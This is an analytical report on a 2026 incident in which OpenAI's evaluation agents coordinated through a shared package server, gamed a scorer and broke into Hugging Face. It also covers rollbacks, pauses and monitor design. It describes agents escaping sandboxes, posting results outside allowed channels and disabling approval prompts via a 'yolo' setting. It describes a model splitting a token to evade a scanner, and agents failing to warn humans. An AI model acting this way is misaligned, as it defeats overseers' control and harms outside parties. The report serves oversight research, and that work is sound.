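In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes with some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they found they could leave notes for one another on a server that supplied software packages to all of them.

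The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
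| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic brings the server down, responders investigate again, take it offline and revoke the agents' access. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume with a rebuilt server. |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in. |
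| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems leads staff to begin stopping the evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. |

The first note came 60 days before the break-in, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. OpenAI did not detect the break-in while it was happening. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later was about a separate incident, in which agents had attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure.

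People at OpenAI made two decisions that let the agents continue. The responders on 27 June correctly recognised that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff did not think this was a reason to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI responded forcefully to a narrower problem, which was that agents had gained administrator control of the server. Staff closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered. They repaired the server, and the evaluations resumed two days after the alert.

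Rebuilding the server also deleted all the agents' notes. That might have ended the drift if it had existed only in those notes. But the research model behind most of the incident had been in training while the first message board existed, and its agents soon found another way to leave notes on the new server.

### How quickly the agents organised

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did after the evaluations resumed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test. Late on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help.

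Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, more than six a minute, which would be hard for one person to follow. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked for the whole test. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

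On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face that it should not have been able to see. The share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. According to OpenAI, the agents gained high-level control across several Hugging Face clusters less than 13 hours after first running commands on one of the company's machines.

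The agents already had a cheat that would have earned them full marks, but they had read a published paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. Although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of this improved their scores.

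Behaviour in these evaluations drifted toward what the agents believed would earn reward, whereas in training it drifts toward what actually earns it. A developer who watched only the scores would therefore have seen no sign of the later effort.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Others had doubts but carried on because their peers were doing it. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. They found three to six that considered it and none that did. The agents therefore provided no near-miss reports, although their written reasoning openly described what they were doing.

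Much of the trouble came from tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. This fits the finding by Roth and colleagues that models cheat more when games are harder.

The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. Before the evaluations began, OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks or given agents an acceptable way to stop, and neither step would have required anyone to work as fast as the agents.

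### What OpenAI later found in its training runs

After the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to search millions of past episodes for similar behaviour. In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment outside their task, especially when the tools they needed were missing or broken. Some of these attempts earned reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

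The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the total would have missed this increase.

OpenAI thinks the habit began with legitimate training in teamwork. It trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and some apparently learned to look for partners even when the tool was off. An agent would leave a note for its own use, another would find it, and both could benefit. Training then reinforced the habit.

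Drift during a task and drift in training can reinforce each other. A shortcut an agent finds during a training task can end up in the weights, and deleting the note will not then remove it. This is probably partly why the message board returned so soon after 7 July, though OpenAI has not tested a copy of the model that trained without a message board.

All this evidence was in OpenAI's records before the break-in. The company was already monitoring the reasoning of models in many of its major training runs, but it improved its monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The monitors it had in May might have shown a much less obvious trend.

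### Were the agents too fast, or did people miss the warnings?

Most of the evidence for blaming speed comes from the week after the evaluations resumed. The agents got from a freshly rebuilt server to Hugging Face's systems in just over three days. They could work through the night and pass a discovery to hundreds of others at once. A weekly review would probably have missed the whole attack, and even a daily one could have missed the hours on 11 July when most of the agents joined.

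But the agents had not moved fast over the previous two months. Counting from the first note, m/v in the timing condition was 60 days and the correction latency was 68 days. Staff had seen both the message board and the unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its public summary the same day that they "should have".

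The warnings also reached different people. One team knew about the message board in late May, the on-call staff heard about it in June, and the leaders of the July response apparently had neither warning. Similarly, no department could see how much of the *Herald*'s safety margin the others had used up. OpenAI's monitoring tools worked at computer speed, but they could not ensure that teams told each other what they had seen.

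OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring, which reads models' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. On 19 July, staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. If they had responded that quickly to a page a day before the break-in, they would have been in time to prevent it. OpenAI's older reasoning monitors might also have helped, but it was not running them on these evaluations.

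This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI made it after studying the incident. It also assumes that the people paged would have stopped the run. On 27 June, responders got an alert and found the right cause, but the run continued. OpenAI has since told responders to pause after a severe alert unless they can quickly rule out a problem.

Hindsight may make the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's account does not give the number of other strange alerts that its staff investigated and rightly dismissed that spring. If there were hundreds, letting one more run continue was an understandable mistake. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then agents had taken control of a server and brought it down.

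The evidence favours the second reading. The agents' speed made the final week much more dangerous, but people had several chances to act before then. Even in that week, a response within hours of the first signs would have been fast enough. The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents drift too fast for people to correct, and much stronger evidence that an organisation can fail to act when it has enough time.

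That judgement depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, and OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, all about the agents and the test. The training events in May, the company's response and its planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

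Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good data. Their first transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI then supplied a set that covered over 90%. This was far too much to read, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found several mistakes in that analysis and expect that others remain. METR also acknowledged that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outside investigators had influenced some judgement calls in drafting the report.

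The independent evidence is therefore much stronger on how fast the agents moved than on why people did not stop them. OpenAI's admissions about its own staff are credible because they are embarrassing, but the company may not have described every warning. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident, which could reveal more about the decision of 27 June.

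## Can correction be made as fast as the drift?

OpenAI had time to act before its agents reached Hugging Face, and it had tools that no shipping company or space agency has had. These tools are the best case against the argument from timing. A developer can record every episode, stop a run between two training steps, and test a copy of the model in the situation where the original misbehaved. It can then resume from a checkpoint saved before the misbehaviour began. If these tools work, correction should speed up along with the drift.

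Complete logs take little storage. The SimHack runs averaged 59,000 episodes each, which would fill about 350 megabytes per run at a thousand words per episode. Models also seem to have trouble falsifying logs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from before the July incidents, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents if developers applied it. OpenAI later found that some of its models had tried to tamper with their message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader, but none of the attempts it found changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

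A pause also freezes a model more completely than it could freeze an organisation. After *Challenger*, NASA stopped flying for more than two and a half years, during which engineers left and memories faded. A model's weights don't change while a run is stopped, so v in the timing condition is zero and investigators can take as long as they like. While the model stays inside a sealed-off computer, its cheating harms nobody outside.

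### Rolling back a training run

Anthropic's rollback of Mythos Preview in February 2026 is the clearest success. Anthropic discarded three days of training to return to a checkpoint from before the model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. It also changed the training environments so that the model would not learn the habit again.

Changing the environments was probably the more important half of the repair. In the earlier example of gradual growth, if a developer returned to the checkpoint with 1% cheating but left the loophole open, cheating would be back at 50% in about 46 steps, or less than 12 hours at 15 minutes per step.

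A rollback can only fix problems that somebody has noticed. Discarding three days of training did not fix the scoring error that exposed Mythos Preview's private reasoning. It can also be hard to know how far back to go. Beigi and colleagues found that their model got better at reasoning about exploits before its cheating became sustained, so a checkpoint that hardly cheats may already be close to sustained cheating.

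OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a correction that relied on replay. The company had given some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. When the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not covered, the company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

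OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. Air crash investigators can't test a fix this way, with the same crew in the same storm. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

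But a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If a model misbehaves in one replay out of five, ten replays will all look clean 11% of the time even if nobody has repaired anything. Developers therefore need many replays to tell a repair from luck.

### What a rollback leaves behind

An incident with the same long-running model also showed how little a developer can do once something has left the company. The model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions told participants to submit their results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results there.

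OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. This leak was harmless and arguably useful, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

Rolling back a model can also leave behind what its agents stored in the developer's systems. On 19 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in, agents running on a different internal model searched a shared cache. They found a signing key and code for forging credentials that the earlier agents had left there, and used them to regain administrator access. Restoring an older version of the earlier agents' model would not have prevented this.

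Easy copying helps a developer restore a good model, but it also means there are more places to look when withdrawing a bad one. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in. They later found another checkpoint from that family in use, and shut it down on 29 July.

### The pauses after July

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then decided case by case what could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, staff attacked their own training environments to find weaknesses, strengthened the environments, and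 extended the monitoring. The company's largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI paused training partly because of the break-in and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's policy had committed it to pausing development at that level, and this was the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns.

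Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. Some environments were still paused pending a manual review, and others pending a better version of the classifier that blocks escape attempts.

Outsiders could not easily have known about this. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company wanted time to install live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

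These pauses were long but slow to start. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in 69 days after the first note on the agents' message board. Both companies stopped training after their models had reached other organisations' systems. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer can stop, but weak evidence that it will stop in time.

### Which steps wait for a person?

OpenAI has since set targets for a faster response. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's actions and available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in this system. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams, day or night. If those teams can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is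 false, they are expected to pause the activity.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as an automatic pause, but according to OpenAI, staff decide whether to pause. Anthropic's classifier is automatic, but it stops a single task, not a whole run.

| Step | Who or what takes it, as of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Flag suspicious activity | A program, at both companies |
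| Block an escape attempt and end the task | A program, at Anthropic |
| Pause a run or evaluation after a severe alert | Paged staff, at OpenAI |
| End an evaluation if nobody answers the page | A program that OpenAI was still building |
| Roll back a run and change its environments | People |
| Approve the return of a paused environment | People |

OpenAI's goal is to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

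The Hugging Face break-in gives a rough test of these response times. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a rigged file to Hugging Face. Within three minutes, one of the company's servers had opened the file and returned private configuration data, and by 05:04 the credentials were on the agents' message board. If the upload had been the first warning, a response that took an hour would have come about half an hour too late to keep the credentials secret, but more than ten hours before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. Only a program that blocked the upload could have prevented the first loss of data.

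When a model drifts during training, a response within an hour is easily fast enough if each training step takes 15 minutes. It is far too slow for a run as fast as the Qwen run, where a program would have to stop the training.

### Why approval steps disappear

Developers could instead ask a person to approve each risky action before the model takes it. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that this step tends not to last. When a system can repair a software flaw in seconds, the approval "is not a safeguard but a bottleneck", and the organisation removes it. Ghanem also cites research that found that both experts and novices stop checking properly when a system is usually right.

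Waiting for human approval can take up most of an agent's time. Suppose an agent takes an action every five seconds, and a person needs a minute to approve one. If every action needs approval, the agent spends 92% of its time waiting. If one action in 100 needs it, the agent spends 11% of its time waiting. A manager under pressure will want to move from the first arrangement to the second, and perhaps then to one action in 1,000. Each change looks sensible, especially if the reviewers have been approving everything anyway. But the correction mechanism is then drifting too, as it did when NASA's rule on in-flight anomalies weakened.

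An agent may remove the approval step. In one of OpenAI's replays, the long-running model started a second coding agent with a setting called "yolo", which turns off approval requests and sandboxing. It did this to reach a tool it could have used without the setting. OpenAI classed the case as low-severity.

Ghanem proposes that an accountable person decide in advance what the machine may do at full speed, and limit this to actions the organisation can reverse in a tolerable time. People review those actions afterwards. Any other action has to wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it. Ghanem also wants a way to halt the system from outside, since an attacker who has corrupted a model may have corrupted every check that runs on the same model. A simple independent program could trigger the halt, as long as a person is responsible for its thresholds.

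This fits training well. Weight updates can be reversed as long as the checkpoints exist, so nobody needs to approve each one. Connecting the model to the internet may have irreversible results, and it happens rarely enough that a person can approve it each time.

### Automatic halts in financial markets

Stock exchanges faced the same problem more than a decade earlier, when programs began trading faster than people could follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index in 13 minutes, while buyers were disappearing. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the official investigation, reports that a safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 pm. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and prices began to recover.

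The halt did not stop the fund manager's program, which kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds was enough because there were already willing buyers who could respond almost at once.

Individual shares had no equivalent safeguard. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the US market regulators the CFTC and the SEC, found more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. That June the SEC approved a rule that, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), required exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

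Those limits did not protect firms from their own software. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital switched on new code that a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight's system sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders, and more than 4 million trades went through. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) puts the loss at over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

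Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff tried a kind of rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse by activating the same fault on those servers. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's reading of the case, concludes that trading firms need controls that halt a system in response to its own abnormal behaviour.

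Automatic halts can also add to the disorder. By 2015 US exchanges had replaced the 10% rule with price bands that moved with each share's price. On 24 August, after steep falls in Chinese shares, the American market opened in turmoil. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, an average of 2.7 each, so many resumed trading and were then halted again.

Exchange-traded funds were affected most. Such a fund holds a basket of shares, and traders keep its price close to the basket's value by comparing the two. When some of those shares had stopped trading or not yet opened, traders could not work out what the fund was worth or hedge their purchases, so many did not trade. Some funds then fell far below the value of their holdings, which set off more halts. Each halt followed a rule that was sensible for a single security, but together the halts removed information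 that traders in other securities needed.

A developer could create a milder version of this problem by giving every training environment its own automatic stop. If the stops removed half the environments from a run, the model would train on a different mix, possibly with a smaller share of alignment environments. Pausing the whole run would be safer than continuing with the remaining environments.

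### Where the comparison breaks down

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed fixed rules, so they resumed after a halt without having learned how to avoid the next one. A model in training might learn to avoid halts without behaving any better, which is why Anthropic modified the version of its classifier used in training.

OpenAI's long-running model found a blind spot of this sort within a single task. It was trying to recover other systems' private solutions, but a scanner blocked its command because the command contained an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in its code. It openly explained that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A price limit is less prone to this weakness because it directly restricts what the exchange wants to control, whereas a scanner looks for a sign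 of what it is meant to prevent.

Exchanges also have authority over everyone who trades on them. When the futures exchange stopped trading in its contract in 2010, it did so for every trader at once, so nobody could gain by carrying on. Exchanges can even cancel trades made at clearly mistaken prices, and the rollback binds both sides. No institution can stop every AI developer or undo the exposure of Hugging Face's secrets. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), US lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August 2026 to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

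The futures halt also had the advantage that buyers came back on their own, so the exchange did not have to understand why prices had fallen. A training run that resumes after a pause will continue exactly as before unless somebody has found and fixed the fault. For AI, a five-second halt would be useful only for blocking an action, and people would still need hours or weeks to diagnose the fault.

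### Recognising new kinds of failure

A program can respond instantly only to something it can recognise. OpenAI's tests missed the long-running model's failures because nobody had anticipated them, and the company concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. Its successful replays used failures it had already found, so they are weak evidence of how the new safeguards would handle a different failure.

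Developers hope that more capable monitors will fill the gap, and these are usually language models themselves. Ghanem's paper explains the risk with a formula from older work on software reliability. Let b be the chance that a model misbehaves in a given situation, and t the chance that the monitor misses it. The share of situations with undetected misbehaviour is then:

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

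The covariance is positive if the monitor tends to fail in the same situations as the model. For example, 10% of situations might confuse both. In those, the model misbehaves half the time and the monitor misses 80% of the misbehaviour. In the rest, the model misbehaves 1% of the time and the monitor misses 5% of it. Multiplying the average misbehaviour rate by the average miss rate gives undetected misbehaviour in about 0.7% of situations. The true figure is 4%, more than five times as high.

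Something like this happened when one of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's mistaken belief that the internet it could reach was simulated. Ghanem cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make the problem worse over time. Using monitors from different developers should help somewhat, though many models learn from overlapping data. Fixed checks, such as a firewall that refuses all outside connections, are a better last defence because they work whatever the model believes, but they cover only the dangers their designers thought of.

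### When is a false alarm cheap?

Faster correction leaves less time to check whether an alarm is real. How much this matters depends mainly on how much work each alarm stops. If a developer runs 100,000 episodes a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will raise ten false alarms a day. Ending those ten episodes would barely slow the run, but pausing the whole run for an hour each time would waste ten hours a day, and the developer would soon turn the monitor off.

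It therefore makes sense to let programs stop single tasks on weak evidence but require stronger evidence before they stop a run. Anthropic's classifier already works on single tasks, and OpenAI says it is building a system of graded responses. OpenAI also started the session monitor for its long-running model on deliberately cautious settings, and has since adjusted them to interrupt people less. It says this has not weakened the safeguards, but a series of such adjustments could gradually do so, so it would be wise to replay the recorded failures after each one.

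For a whole run, a simple rule is to pause when the expected harm from continuing exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing for nothing, the developer should pause when:

p > C / (C + H)

If a false pause costs $200,000 and a real incident causes $20 million of harm, the threshold for pausing is about 1%. But most of the harm may fall on others, as it did at Hugging Face. A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm as its own will not pause until p reaches about 9%. So the on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June could have been sensibly protecting their employer's time while making the wrong decision for everyone else.

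### The price of stopping

Monitoring uses a lot of computing power even when it never raises an alarm. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers, though this varies a lot between tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it. With a fixed number of chips, a developer that monitored everything would do about 17% less work, losing about two months' work a year, much more than it would lose in a single two-week pause.

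OpenAI says its stronger safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. Such large expenses and delays make it more credible that both companies took the problem seriously. They also create the pressure Rasmussen described, since every manager who wants to end a pause early or run a lighter monitor will have a good economic reason.

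Competition adds to that pressure, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for stock market listings at the time. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".
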